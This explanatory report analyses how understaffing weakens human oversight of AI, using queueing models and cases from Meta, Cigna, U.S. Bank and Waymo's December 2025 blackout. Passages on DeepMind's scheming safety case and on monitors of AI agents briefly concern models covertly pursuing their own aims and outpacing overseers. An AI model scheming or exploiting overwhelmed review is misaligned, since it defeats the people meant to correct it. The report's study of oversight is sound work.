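# How staffing failures undermine human oversight of AI

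## What human oversight depends on

Human oversight of an AI system means that people monitor the system and can correct, override or stop it. Lawmakers and companies rely on it where automated decisions could do serious harm. The European Union's AI Act requires it for systems classed as high-risk, including software used in hiring, credit scoring and medicine. Social media companies promise that people will make the hardest decisions about what stays online, and operators of driverless cars employ staff to help when a vehicle's software cannot handle a situation. All these arrangements depend on someone with the right skills being at work when needed. Even when the software works exactly as designed, oversight can fail because no such person is available. The employer may have hired too few people, left the night shift empty or lost its experienced staff, or a contractor may have laid off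 its team.

In this report, a reviewer is anyone whose job is to check an AI system's outputs or answer its requests for help, whatever their job title. Reviewers include moderators, who decide whether online content breaks a platform's rules or the law, and remote assistants, who answer questions sent by driverless cars. Many reviewers work for a vendor, an outside company that employs them on behalf of the firm running the AI system.

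Overseers also differ in how directly they are involved in decisions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a person "in the loop", who approves each decision, from a person "on the loop", who watches and steps in on exceptions, and a person "over the loop", who sets objectives and reviews overall performance. In-the-loop control is the strongest and the slowest. An absence there also has the most immediate effect, because the next decision either stops or goes through unchecked, whereas a month-long absence over the loop may go unnoticed.

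*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework that draws on computer science, psychology, philosophy and law, states that oversight "does not arise incidentally". An organisation has to assign people to the role, train them and give them a place in its structure.

### One case, from flag to training data

Meta's software checks new Facebook posts against the company's rules and acts by itself when the answer is clear. It is often unclear whether a post is bullying, because that depends on how two people know each other, so the software flags possible bullying for a person to review. It keeps flagging posts at the same rate even when no reviewer is available.

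The post then joins a review queue, the cases waiting for a reviewer's decision. Meta's account of its priorities, updated in November 2024, lists three factors that set the order: how much harm the content could do, how fast people are sharing it, and how likely it is to break the rules. Meta's *How review teams work* adds that each reviewer has their own queue and that difficult cases go to people with the right subject and language expertise. When a reviewer is missing, the remaining reviewers still handle the highest-priority cases, and the rest wait longer. A cruel post shared among a dozen classmates could wait a long time because it is not spreading fast. Routing by language confines each gap to fewer posts but makes it more severe, because a company with thousands of reviewers may have only one on duty who reads the language in question. A large headcount therefore does not guarantee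 cover, meaning a qualified reviewer on duty at every hour the system runs.

The reviewer then decides whether to leave the post up, take it down, or escalate it to a specialist. If there is no reviewer, the post is still either visible or hidden in the meantime, so the system's default in effect determines the outcome. In engineering terms, a system that fails open lets cases through when review is missing, and one that fails closed blocks them. MITRE, an American non-profit, includes failing open in its public catalogue of software weaknesses. According to its entry, the usual motive is to keep the product functioning and hold down administration and support costs, but administrators end up with a false sense of security.

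Designers of AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks by operating other software) must decide what an agent should do when it asks for permission and nobody replies. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that after a set number of minutes the agent should ask again, go ahead with a safe default, or abort. *CAGE-1* (2026), a framework for evaluating agents inside companies, is stricter and says that the system should fail closed (block the action), escalate, or narrow the action when authority is absent. Failing closed can also harm people. A bank's system that blocks every unreviewed payment will delay somebody's rent, and a driverless car that stops to wait for a remote assistant may block traffic.

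A decision matters only once it takes effect, which may be too late to help. If the moderator removes the post after three days, the classmates will already have read it. For handovers from an AI agent to a person, *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends separately timing when someone acknowledges the request and when someone is in competent control, and recording what the agent did during the delay. Timing the two separately is useful for judging a thinly staffed shift, because whoever is on duty can acknowledge an alert within seconds and then spend an hour looking for a colleague who knows what to do about it.

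The person who wrote a post, or its target, may appeal a moderation decision. An appeal can be the first time a human looks at a case that software decided alone, which makes it a natural way to make up for missing human review earlier on. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI*, updated in March 2026 as the company moved more of this work to AI, lists the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts among the tasks that stay with people. But appeals also take reviewers' time. Where the same staff shortage affects both the first review and the appeal, the appeal cannot make up for what the first review missed.

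Finally, Meta uses every decision its reviewers make to train its software. When no reviewer is available to make a decision, the software has no example to learn from. If the shortage is in one language, the software gets the fewest corrections in that language, and its mistakes there can persist after the vacancy is filled.

### Staffing failure and automation bias

Human oversight can fail because nobody qualified is there in time to decide, which is a staffing failure, or because a reviewer is there but defers to the machine, which is automation bias. This report is about staffing failure, but much of the research on human oversight concerns automation bias, and the evidence for it is good. In a randomised trial by Wang and colleagues, cited in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), 40 clinicians looked for a torn knee ligament on MRI scans, and the researchers attributed 45.5% of the errors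 made with AI assistance to automation bias. Every scan in that trial had a clinician to review it, so the trial did not test staffing failure.

Deference to the machine and gaps in staffing need different remedies. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), on the use of AI to build and test software, proposes that reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's, and that managers insert known faults into the work to keep reviewers alert. Both measures address deference, but neither helps when no reviewer is on duty.

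The distinction is less clear when a reviewer is present but has far too much to do. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in applications of language models, separates substantive review, in which someone questions the evidence, from ceremonial review, which is a formal sign-off. It reports repeated warnings in the literature that overload turns substantive review into ceremonial review. Research on patent examiners, cited by Naito (2026) in *Flow-by-Flow*, provides some evidence. After promotions reduced the hours they had for each application, examiners searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were on average less likely to be valid.

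*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small exercise in which participants had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marking of 82 test answers, or under 15 seconds an answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. The exercise was part of workshops on designing better screens for reviewers, so it doesn't measure how often reviewers face this pressure at work. But if reviewers approve cases without properly checking them because their employer assigned two people to the work of six, the cause is understaffing, even if psychological effects follow, and teaching those two people about automation bias would not remove it.

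Faas and colleagues also discuss an earlier analysis by Sarah Sterz and colleagues, who argue that overseers are effective only if they have the means to intervene, know enough to recognise a risk, are in command of themselves (not exhausted, for instance), and want to do the job properly. Staffing can affect all four conditions. An absent reviewer meets none of them. A recruit in the first week may not know enough, a reviewer on a double shift may be too tired, and one in a bitter dispute with the employer may no longer care.

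### Why a second reviewer may not be enough

A single point of failure is a part whose loss stops the whole system from working. TechTarget's *single point of failure (SPOF)* gives the example of a data centre where only one server runs an application. The only moderator on duty who reads Burmese is also a single point of failure, as is the only manager with authority to halt a system.

The standard remedy is redundancy, meaning a spare. But one event can disable several safeguards that were counted as independent, which is called a common-cause failure. Electropedia's *common cause failures* (2015), an entry in the international electrotechnical vocabulary, notes that the possibility of such failures makes redundancy less effective. *On the definition of common-cause failures*, a technical note in the journal *Nuclear Safety*, reports that they have occurred in virtually all complex systems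 that rely on redundancy and that they contribute heavily to the risk of running a nuclear plant.

The arithmetic is short. Suppose an organisation puts two reviewers on each shift, either of whom could do the job alone, and each is absent 10% of the time through illness, leave or the like. If the absences are independent, both are away on 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01 of shifts, or 1%. Now add an event that removes both at once, such as a strike, a closed office or a cancelled vendor contract, and give it a 5% chance on any shift. Nobody is there on those 5% of shifts, and on the other 95% the old 1% still applies:

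0.05 + (0.95 × 0.01) = 0.0595, or about 6%.

A system that runs three shifts a day would then have about 65 unattended shifts a year, when the organisation had expected 11. The percentages are invented, but the pattern holds whenever an event that keeps both people away is more likely than both being absent by coincidence. In that case, hiring more people into the same arrangement helps very little.

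| Reviewers on the shift | Nobody there, if absences are independent | Nobody there, with a 5% shared event added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 14.5% |
| 2 | 1% | 6.0% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.1% |

Putting the second reviewer out of the event's reach, for example in another city and with another employer, helps much more than adding a third reviewer in the same room. If the event can remove only one of the two, both are missing on (0.05 × 0.10) + (0.95 × 0.01) = 0.0145 of shifts, or about 1.5%.

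### Why the weakness stays hidden

An organisation's compliance file is unlikely to reveal staffing failures. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes a checklist that an auditor might use under the AI Act. It would cover whether the overseer has had adequate training, whether the overseer knows about the human tendency to trust machines too much, and whether there is a stop button. A company could truthfully tick all three while the overseer's post was vacant, because the items describe the role, and whether anyone fills it on a given night depends on a roster that a different department manages.

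The people who review an AI system's work are often employed by a different company from the one that developed it. EU law distinguishes the provider, which develops an AI system or has it developed and markets it under its own name, from the deployer, which uses it in its work. The provider can specify what a reviewer should be able to do, but the deployer decides how many reviewers to employ. If the deployer buys the review work from a vendor, the vacancies appear in the vendor's personnel records, and the notice period is in a contract that the auditor may never ask to see. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* similarly concludes that in the European market, until late 2027, contracts will determine whether the human fallback actually exists, if anything does.

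Vague descriptions of oversight make the problem worse. *Humanwashing* (2026) attributes part of this vagueness to regulation that left out systems in which a human played a role, which gave companies a reason to claim a "human in the loop" and say no more. Careful organisations can be vague too. Google DeepMind wrote a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough, on whether its models can scheme, meaning covertly pursue aims of their own. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) objects that the argument relied on human oversight without adequately specifying what that oversight involved in practice. DeepMind had identified some related weaknesses itself.

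Performance figures can mislead as well. Naito observes that an institution responds to the errors its reviewers catch, which are only some of the errors made. Suppose software decides 10,000 cases and gets 200 wrong. A full team that catches 90% of the errors logs 180 and misses 20. A depleted team that catches 40% logs 80 and misses 120. Six times as many errors now reach the public, but the number logged has fallen by more than half, so a manager could easily conclude that the software had improved.

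### What researchers propose to measure

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 treat this as an organisational problem. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, use the phrase "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which a reviewer exists but cannot in practice judge independently. They want organisations to set aside a minimum amount of review time for safety-critical decisions, and to track the average time per case, the share of planted errors that reviewers find, and how often reviewers override or escalate. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), on the use of AI to do AI research, defines an "oversight gap" as the difference between the oversight a process needs and the oversight it gets. Human labour is part of the capacity to close that gap, but the paper warns that a company with that capacity may decline to use it because of cost.

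*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), which the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, makes the most practical proposal. It recommends that organisations set a maximum workload that a reviewer can sustain, and monitor how long items have been waiting as well as the speed and results of review. When the workload exceeds the limit, the organisation should slow the system, pause its less important agents or add reviewers. This ties the system's speed to the number of reviewers available.

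This literature offers more argument than evidence. Kasneci and Kasneci call their article a perspective and don't estimate how common fictional oversight is, and Naito describes the central constraint in *Flow-by-Flow* as an uncalibrated hypothesis. Some common measures can also miss staffing gaps. Average review time and override rates count only reviewed cases, so both can look normal through a long period with nobody on duty. The age of the oldest waiting case or a count of hours without cover would reveal the gap. Utilisation (the share of available reviewer time that incoming cases take up) and turnover (the share of the workforce that leaves and is replaced in a given period) would give earlier warning.

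Turnover also limits what testing can establish. Langer and colleagues look for a workable combination of checklists, which require few resources but can assume that oversight works, and experiments that check whether overseers catch errors, which require far more. They leave open how often to repeat the experiments and whether a change of personnel should trigger a new one. A team that passes in March may have left by September, and its certificate would still be on file even if nobody had tested the new team.

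## How many reviewers a queue needs

A review team keeps up with its queue only if it can decide cases at least as fast as they arrive. Utilisation expresses this as a single number:

utilisation = (cases arriving per hour × hours per case) ÷ reviewers on duty

Suppose software flags 600 posts an hour and a reviewer needs 3 minutes, or 0.05 hours, for each. That creates 600 × 0.05 = 30 hours of work every hour, enough to keep 30 reviewers fully busy. With 33 on duty, utilisation is 30 ÷ 33, or 91%. With 29 on duty, the team can decide only 580 cases an hour, so the backlog grows by 20 an hour and reaches 160 by the end of an eight-hour shift. If 33 reviewers then take over, they can decide 60 more cases an hour than arrive, so clearing the backlog takes them 2 hours and 40 minutes.

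### Why waits grow before the team is full

A queue that receives 30 hours of work an hour needs more than 30 reviewers, because cases arrive unevenly and some take longer than others. A reviewer who has nothing to do for ten minutes at noon cannot save those minutes for a rush at one o'clock. That time is lost, but the cases that pile up during the rush still have to be reviewed.

The simplest model of this is the M/M/1 queue. It has a single reviewer (the "1"), cases that arrive at random, and review times that vary at random around an average. The average wait before a review starts is:

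average wait = time per case × utilisation ÷ (1 − utilisation)

As utilisation approaches 1, the denominator approaches zero and the wait grows without limit. For one reviewer who needs 3 minutes per case on average:

| Cases arriving per hour | Utilisation | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 3 minutes |
| 16 | 80% | 12 minutes |
| 18 | 90% | 27 minutes |
| 19 | 95% | 57 minutes |
| 19.8 | 99% | nearly 5 hours |

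Going from 18 cases an hour to 19 more than doubles the wait.

A team that shares one queue does much better, because a case waits only if every reviewer is busy. The Erlang C formula, named after the Danish engineer who worked out the mathematics of telephone exchanges, gives the probability of that. Multiplying this probability by the time per case, and dividing by the number of reviewers beyond the minimum needed to keep up, gives the average wait. For the 600 flags an hour:

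| Reviewers on duty | Utilisation | Share of cases that wait | Average wait, all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | 97% | 80% | 2.4 minutes |
| 32 | 94% | 63% | 57 seconds |
| 33 | 91% | 49% | 29 seconds |
| 35 | 86% | 28% | 10 seconds |

At 91% utilisation, cases wait an average of about half a minute for a team of 33 and half an hour for a lone reviewer. Routing by language removes much of the larger team's advantage. If the 33 reviewers work as eleven language teams of three, each with an equal share of the flags, the average wait rises to about 9 minutes. Headcount and utilisation stay the same, so a manager who looks only at those two figures would not notice the longer wait.

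Both formulas assume a steady average arrival rate. That rate jumps when one event sets off many requests at once, as happened to Waymo's remote assistants during a San Francisco blackout in December 2025. The formulas also assume that reviewers take cases in order of arrival, but Meta's reviewers don't.

The acceptable wait depends on how soon the harm becomes permanent. *SARC* (2026), a framework for governing AI agents, applies Erlang C to the requests that agents send to human operators and compares the expected wait with the time in which an action can still be undone. If the wait is longer, oversight does not work even though utilisation is below 100%. The organisation then has to add operators, send them fewer requests, block that kind of action, or treat a request as refused when nobody reaches it in time. *SARC* requires a declared rule of refusal for this last case, and describes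 having a human in the loop as "a measurable property of the queueing system". It also points out that deciding when an agent must ask for help in effect sets the number of operators, so the two decisions have to be made together.

The arrival rate can also depend on how well the rest of the work is going. *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (2026) simulates teams that mix programmers and AI agents. In the simulation, the backlog grows each period by the number of new requests for help and shrinks by the number that people resolve. As technical debt (postponed repairs and shortcuts in the code) builds up, the agents send more requests for the same amount of work. A team that saves time by postponing repairs may therefore need more reviewers later.

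### From seats to a roster

These figures count the people at their desks at any one time. Staffing one seat around the clock takes 168 hours of work a week. After leave, illness, training, meetings and breaks, one employee might provide 30 productive hours a week. Each seat therefore needs 168 ÷ 30 = 5.6 people, and 33 seats need about 185.

The same multiplication applies to small teams, where it is a greater burden. Keeping one Burmese-reading moderator on duty at all times takes six people who read Burmese, even if there are barely enough Burmese posts to occupy one of them. The cost of covering a minor language can therefore depend very little on the number of cases.

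The 30 hours allow for average absence, but more people can be absent on a given shift. If three of the 33 reviewers call in sick on the same night, utilisation is 100% and the backlog won't reliably shrink. An organisation that wants 33 reviewers present on nearly every shift has to schedule more than 33.

### Less time for each case

If more cases keep arriving than a team can review, the backlog grows unless reviewers spend less time on each case or the organisation has its system flag fewer. A growing backlog is at least visible. A manager can use either of the other two adjustments to bring utilisation back below 100% without hiring anyone, because the formula includes both time per case and the number of arrivals.

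Reviewers may hurry even when no one tells them to. *Queue & AI* (2026) models a reviewer who decides how carefully to check AI-written drafts while other tasks wait. In the model, further checking is worthwhile only if the suspected risk of an error passes a threshold. This threshold rises with congestion, because time spent on one draft then delays more work. It falls when a missed error would do more damage or when checking is more effective. Even a conscientious reviewer would therefore reasonably check less when the queue is long.

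*To let content be or not be* (Chatterjee, Gupta and Thomas, 2025) studied this kind of pressure through in-depth interviews with 16 commercial moderators in India. The University of Queensland's *Judgement call* (2025) gives their usual workload as around 1,500 items in an eight-hour shift, or 15 to 20 seconds each. At 3 minutes each, the same items would take 75 hours. The moderators commonly chose whichever decision took the least time, did quick cases first and left complicated ones outstanding.

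*Hard labour conditions of online moderators directly affect how well the internet is policed* (2025) is based on sixteen interviews by three researchers, who also watched some moderators work by screen-share. One moderator needed two steps to remove a post or end a live stream but four to make content less visible. To save time she skipped content that needed the longer procedure, so impersonations, for instance, often stayed up until another moderator intervened. Another, told by a supervisor to clear every word the software highlighted, did so without looking at the context. Employers also expected at least 95% accuracy. Sixteen interviews can't establish how common these habits are or how many wrong decisions they cause, but the researchers observed them directly, which makes them harder to dismiss as complaints about a tiring job.

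Doctors at Cigna, an American health insurer, spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each of over 300,000 denials in two months of 2022, according to internal records that ProPublica examined with The Capitol Forum, another news organisation. That is about 100 hours in total. Cigna's software compares a patient's diagnosis with a list of the tests and procedures that the company accepts for it, and flags mismatches. Company doctors then sign off on the denials in batches. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team created the list, said that reviewing every rejection by hand would mean hiring many more medical directors. Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that it created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them.

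*A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her ...* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) reports that Cigna's own spreadsheets listed four minutes for deciding whether to approve a treatment in advance. By a rough calculation, reviewing 300,000 claims at that pace would take 20,000 hours, or the full working time of nearly 80 doctors for two months. Cigna shared the spreadsheets with just over 70 doctors. Claims for a routine blood test are simpler to decide than most advance approvals, so four minutes is probably too high, but even one minute each would have occupied about 20 doctors.

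The spreadsheets also gave each doctor a percentage score. Rucker and Armstrong reproduced 87% of the scores exactly by multiplying each doctor's cases by the allotted times and dividing by the hours worked, which is the utilisation formula applied to one person. Cigna said the reporters' copy was inaccurate and that it used the spreadsheet primarily to check that it had enough medical directors. But it had also put one doctor, Debby Day, on a plan that required a score of at least 70% and warned her that she could lose her job. Some of her colleagues scored above 100%, which means they finished cases in less than the allotted time. A company that uses those scores to estimate capacity will conclude that it needs fewer doctors.

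### Fewer flags: the U.S. Bank case

U.S. Bank, one of the largest banks in the United States, limited its number of alerts to fit its staff, according to a U.S. Department of Justice *Statement of Facts* that the bank's parent company accepted as accurate in a settlement. American banks must report suspicious transactions to FinCEN, the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network. From 2004, U.S. Bank used a program called SearchSpace to find transactions worth investigating.

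One part of the program scored transactions each month by how unusual they were for the customer. The bank set this part to produce a fixed number of alerts instead of investigating every transaction above a chosen level of risk. The bank cut that number from 1,500 a month in 2004 to 500 by 2009, even as it grew. In its memoranda, it usually justified the cuts as a way to concentrate investigators on a second part of the program, a set of 22 rules that was better at detecting suspicious activity. But it also capped the number of alerts from the six rules that produced the most. For much of the period, the bank had 25 to 30 investigators.

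The bank's staff understood the problem. FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) quotes an employee who noted as a risk that the number of alerts worked was increasingly based "solely on staffing levels". In December 2009 the officer in charge of the anti-money-laundering programme wrote that reports of suspicious activity were on track to exceed 2007's by 47%, with only 15.6% more staff, and that the team was "stretched dangerously thin". The officer asked for a meeting about hiring, got no answer, and asked again in April 2010. Several months later the bank hired two more investigators.

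The bank measured what it was missing by regularly having investigators check a sample of alerts from just below the cut-off. In November 2011 an employee reported that, across the four rules tested, between 30% and 80% of the sampled alerts had led to a report to the authorities. Colleagues wanted to lower the cut-offs but had nobody to investigate the extra alerts. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the bank stopped the tests in April 2012 chiefly because they kept revealing suspicious activity that it lacked the resources to address. In June 2013 the program flagged over 57,000 customers, possibly including some duplicates, for their wire transfers, and fewer than 100 of them received an investigative review.

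After regulators intervened, the bank reanalysed six months of transactions without the caps and with some other gaps closed. This produced 24,179 additional alerts and 2,121 reports, covering transactions worth about $719 million. About one in 11 of the additional alerts led to a report, a much lower yield than in the tests near the cut-off. Most of the suppressed alerts were therefore probably harmless, and some limit on investigation was reasonable. The bank's mistake was to set the limit by headcount and then stop checking the alerts beyond it.

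A capped queue lets transactions outside the cap go through without review, and nobody records a missed review because the system never flagged them for one. The queue still looks healthy because it has no backlog, utilisation stays below 100%, and every case that reaches an investigator may get a careful review. The bank's main regulator had repeatedly warned against fitting the monitoring to the number of staff, but bank officials did not disclose the caps, even when the regulator asked how they managed alerts.

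The penalties totaled $613 million, according to *U.S. Bancorp Enters into Deferred Prosecution Agreement and Related Resolutions* (2018), a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss. FinCEN later fined a former chief operational risk officer $450,000. By the time of the settlement, the bank employed 228 people whose duties included investigating alerts. In a civil complaint, the U.S. Department of Justice also asked a court to make the bank meet with FinCEN annually for two years and explain why its resources, including staff, were sufficient.

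### When AI agents produce the work

A company can, in an afternoon, double the number of AI agents it runs, whereas a bank's transactions grow with its business. Reid and colleagues use the term "oversight saturation" for the point at which agents act faster and on a larger scale than their human overseers can follow. They warn that saturation can last a long time before any particular failure gets through, so an organisation may not realise it has passed the limit.

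The queue can be long even if reviewers check only suspicious actions. When nearly all actions are harmless, even a low rate of false alarms can overwhelm reviewers (*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, 2026). Suppose a company's agents take 60,000 actions an hour, six of them are harmful, and a monitor catches all six but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. The monitor then flags about 600 harmless actions an hour. At 3 minutes each, reviewing these would occupy all 30 reviewers from the earlier example, who would find about one harmful action in every hundred they check.

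Naito describes growth in such a system with three quantities: the number of outputs that need review, the reviewer time each one requires at the proper depth, and the reviewer time available. The workload is the first multiplied by the second. For example, a team of 33 with work for 30 has a capacity of 1.1 times its workload. If the agents' output doubles every year and the team grows by 10% a year, the workload overtakes capacity in about two months. These growth rates are invented, but a team with an ordinary safety margin will soon lose it if output grows much faster than the team.

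Google DeepMind's case that its model could not do severe harm by scheming assumes that people will oversee AI systems used inside the company at least as well as they oversee employees. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* objects that AI can generate more output than people can realistically review, and that review capacity is unlikely to keep up. The external reviewers also expect commercial pressure to weaken oversight, for example when a company relaxes its permission checks to let agents work faster. They had no staffing figures from DeepMind, so their argument does not show that the company has too few reviewers. A safety case that relies on oversight would need those figures and the rate at which the agents produce work.

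### Whether triage and AI assistance solve the problem

The same team can oversee far more work if better triage removes the trivial cases and good AI summaries halve the time reviewers spend on each of the others.

Some evidence suggests that reviewers catch more when they are sent only selected cases. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites a comparison in which this caught about 15% more bad behaviour than spreading reviewers' attention over everything, with false alarms held at 1%, though it cautions that this was one comparison at one setting. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who is perfectly reliable for a certain number of requests, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further request, down to a minimum of 20%. The simulation used 125 actions by coding agents, many of them chosen to be hard to judge. When the reviewer could handle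 25 requests before tiring, 57% of the dangerous actions got through if every action was sent for review, compared with 42% if only 64% of actions were sent. Turan acknowledges that the result follows from the assumed fatigue, and no people took part, but it does show how an organisation could make itself less safe by asking for more review without hiring more reviewers.

The savings are often smaller than they look, because triage removes the easy cases. Of the 600 flags an hour, suppose 400 are simple and take 1 minute each, and 200 are difficult and take 7 minutes each. The average is 3 minutes. Software that correctly handles all the simple cases removes two thirds of the flags but only 400 of the 1,800 minutes of work. The team still needs more than 23 reviewers to keep up. If a manager cut the team by two thirds, from 30 to 10, the backlog would grow by about 114 difficult cases an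 hour.

AI assistance saves time only if checking the AI's output takes less time than the work it replaces. A reviewer who reads a summary and then has to verify it against the original file does more work than before, and in the *Queue & AI* model this extra checking also delays everyone else's cases. Reviewers can avoid the delay by trusting the summary, but then they may be saving time only by checking less.

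If the saving is real and the time per case halves, the growing company in the example has capacity for 2.2 times its workload, and it takes about 16 months instead of two for the agents' output to exceed what the team can review. That improvement is large, but it happens once, while output keeps doubling. To keep pace without hiring faster, the company would have to keep cutting the time per case or the share of actions that people review. The reply therefore depends on quality holding up after each cut, which the company can find out only by testing.

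Reid and colleagues propose a suitable test, in which an organisation has people judge past cases with enough time and resources, then compares the results with what reviewers catch at their normal workload. The difference estimates how many errors reviewers miss because of the pace of work. The equivalent for triage is the test that U.S. Bank abandoned, in which investigators look at a sample of the cases that the system did not send them. Both tests take time from the same reviewers, so a team at 100% utilisation can run them only by letting the queue grow.

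## Nights, holidays and sudden surges

A review team that keeps up on average can still fall far behind on particular days. Suppose the earlier team of 33, which receives 600 flags an hour and spends 3 minutes on each, has only 20 reviewers on duty on ten public holidays a year. The annual averages barely change, with staffing falling from 33 to 32.6 and utilisation rising from 91% to 92%. But on each holiday the 20 reviewers can decide only 400 cases an hour, so 4,800 cases are waiting after 24 hours. The full team can handle only 60 extra cases an hour, so it needs more than three days to clear them.

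Absences on holidays are correlated because schools close, relatives gather, and many staff ask for the same days off. Christmas therefore causes many absences at once, though managers can predict this months ahead.

Organisations often cover nights and holidays with on-call specialists, who stay at home and start work only if someone rings. A roster may count them as cover, but they have to notice the call, log in or travel, and read the case before deciding anything. If that takes 40 minutes and the harm becomes permanent after ten, they will decide too late to prevent it. The wait is longer if a junior reviewer on the night shift first has to recognise that the case needs a specialist.

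Demand doesn't fall just because fewer people are at work, and it may rise. If flags go up by 40% on one of those holidays, to 840 an hour, the backlog after 24 hours is 10,560 cases, more than double the earlier figure. A large enough surge can also overwhelm a fully staffed team.

### The San Francisco blackout

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, operated about 1,000 cars in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission, which oversees driverless passenger services, in a filing that 829 of its cars were in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m.

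Waymo's software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes the car also asks a remote assistant to confirm that it may go, and waits for the answer. Waymo's public account, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and attributes the delays to a "concentrated spike" in confirmation requests. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment. It was still using them with a much larger fleet, so they could create a lot of work for staff.

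The city's transport agency described the effects on emergency services in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). Its records and Waymo's together give this timeline:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| From 12 p.m. | Traffic lights start to go dark. Waymo's cars have no notable trouble with them at first. |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car to make room for more crews. |
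| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts returning cars to depots because of power cuts at its own facilities. |
| About 5 p.m. | Confirmation requests rise far above normal, and remote assistants take longer to answer. |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out and meets a disabled Waymo car on the way. City staff ring Waymo at 5:28 and again at 5:55. The ambulance arrives 40 minutes late. |
| 5:32 p.m. | Firefighters set out for a fire near Grant Avenue, where a Waymo car blocks one of their units. A dispatcher who rings Waymo for help is still on hold at 5:53. |
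| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its ride service and speeds up efforts to park its cars or recall them. |
| 6 to 8 p.m. | The city receives more reports about driverless cars than at any other time that day. |

Waymo reported 1,593 stoppages among the 829 cars, or almost two per car, so some later accounts were wrong to say that 1,500 robotaxis had stalled. The regulator defines a stoppage as a stop of at least two minutes in which the car cannot proceed without outside help. Waymo cautioned that its total includes stops with other causes, such as heavy traffic, and that it would have to review each one to be sure whether the car had needed an assistant. More than 96% of the stoppages ended with the car driving on by itself.

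People had to retrieve the remaining cars in person. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reports at least 63 retrievals. In KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), a Waymo spokesperson said the company's roadside staff or tow trucks retrieved 62 cars and first responders retrieved two.

City records list 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of the 42, Waymo cars blocked public transport, and one transit vehicle was 41 minutes late. SFMTA considers its transit figures a serious undercount because staff prioritize running the service over paperwork.

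Overloaded assistants do not explain every incident. The car at the substation was in the firefighters' way more than two and a half hours before the surge that Waymo describes. The ambulance delay and the blocked unit near Grant Avenue fit Waymo's explanation better, since both came after 5 p.m. The trouble continued for a time after Waymo suspended the service, probably because cars already on the road still had to get past dark signals to park or reach a depot.

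Waymo also runs a telephone hotline that first responders can call for help with a stuck car. That evening, the city's emergency dispatchers called it 31 times and spent 2 hours and 36 minutes on the calls, most of it on hold. One dispatcher stayed on the line for 53 minutes. Calls to 911 were about 40% above the daily average, mostly for reasons unrelated to driverless cars, so dispatchers were waiting on hold when they had more emergency calls than usual to answer.

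At a city hearing on 2 March 2026, Waymo blamed the slow hotline on the same surge in requests for remote assistance, according to SFCTA. This was a common-cause failure, in which one event slowed both remote assistance and the hotline that was supposed to be the next resort if an assistant did not free a car in time.

During an earlier emergency, on 8 June 2025, dispatchers made five calls totalling 38 minutes and got no effective response until the mayor, Daniel Lurie, texted Waymo. In December he phoned the company's chief executive and asked for the cars to be taken off the road immediately.

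### Seventy assistants for 3,000 cars

The closest public figure for Waymo's staffing that night comes from two months later. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) states that about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars. A bill in the California Assembly would require at least one for every five.

One assistant for every 43 cars may be plenty on a normal day, because Waymo's assistants answer the cars' requests for help, usually within seconds, rather than watch them drive. Seventy assistants can keep up with 3,000 cars as long as the average car needs attention less than 2.3% of the time (70 ÷ 3,000). If each answer takes 30 seconds, each car can request help about every 21 minutes.

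In a blackout, a car may meet a dark traffic signal every minute or two. Suppose 700 cars each send one request every five minutes, and each request takes an assistant 30 seconds. Those requests would occupy 700 × 0.5 ÷ 5 = 70 assistants, which is the entire worldwide team, and the other 2,300 cars would still need help. Both times are assumptions because Waymo keeps its request rates confidential. But a low ratio of staff to cars works only when the cars need help at different times, and a blackout makes them all need it at once.

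Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University and an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, said in Fortune that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He called the event an "operational management failure" because Waymo could not help so many robotaxis at once. He also thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the cars began having trouble, which by its own timeline was about 5 p.m., almost an hour before it acted.

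Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, denied that the event was unusual. She told Axios that California "loses power all the time".

Some experts at first suspected that the blackout had cut the cellular connection between the cars and the assistants. Waymo later attributed the delays to a backlog of requests, which fits the fact that most cars eventually moved on. Smith speculated in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that poor handling of the queue might have made the delays worse. Photographs showed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. If an assistant answers the third car in such a line before the first, the third still cannot move and may have to send another request later. Waymo has since told the city that it created a system for prioritizing problems.

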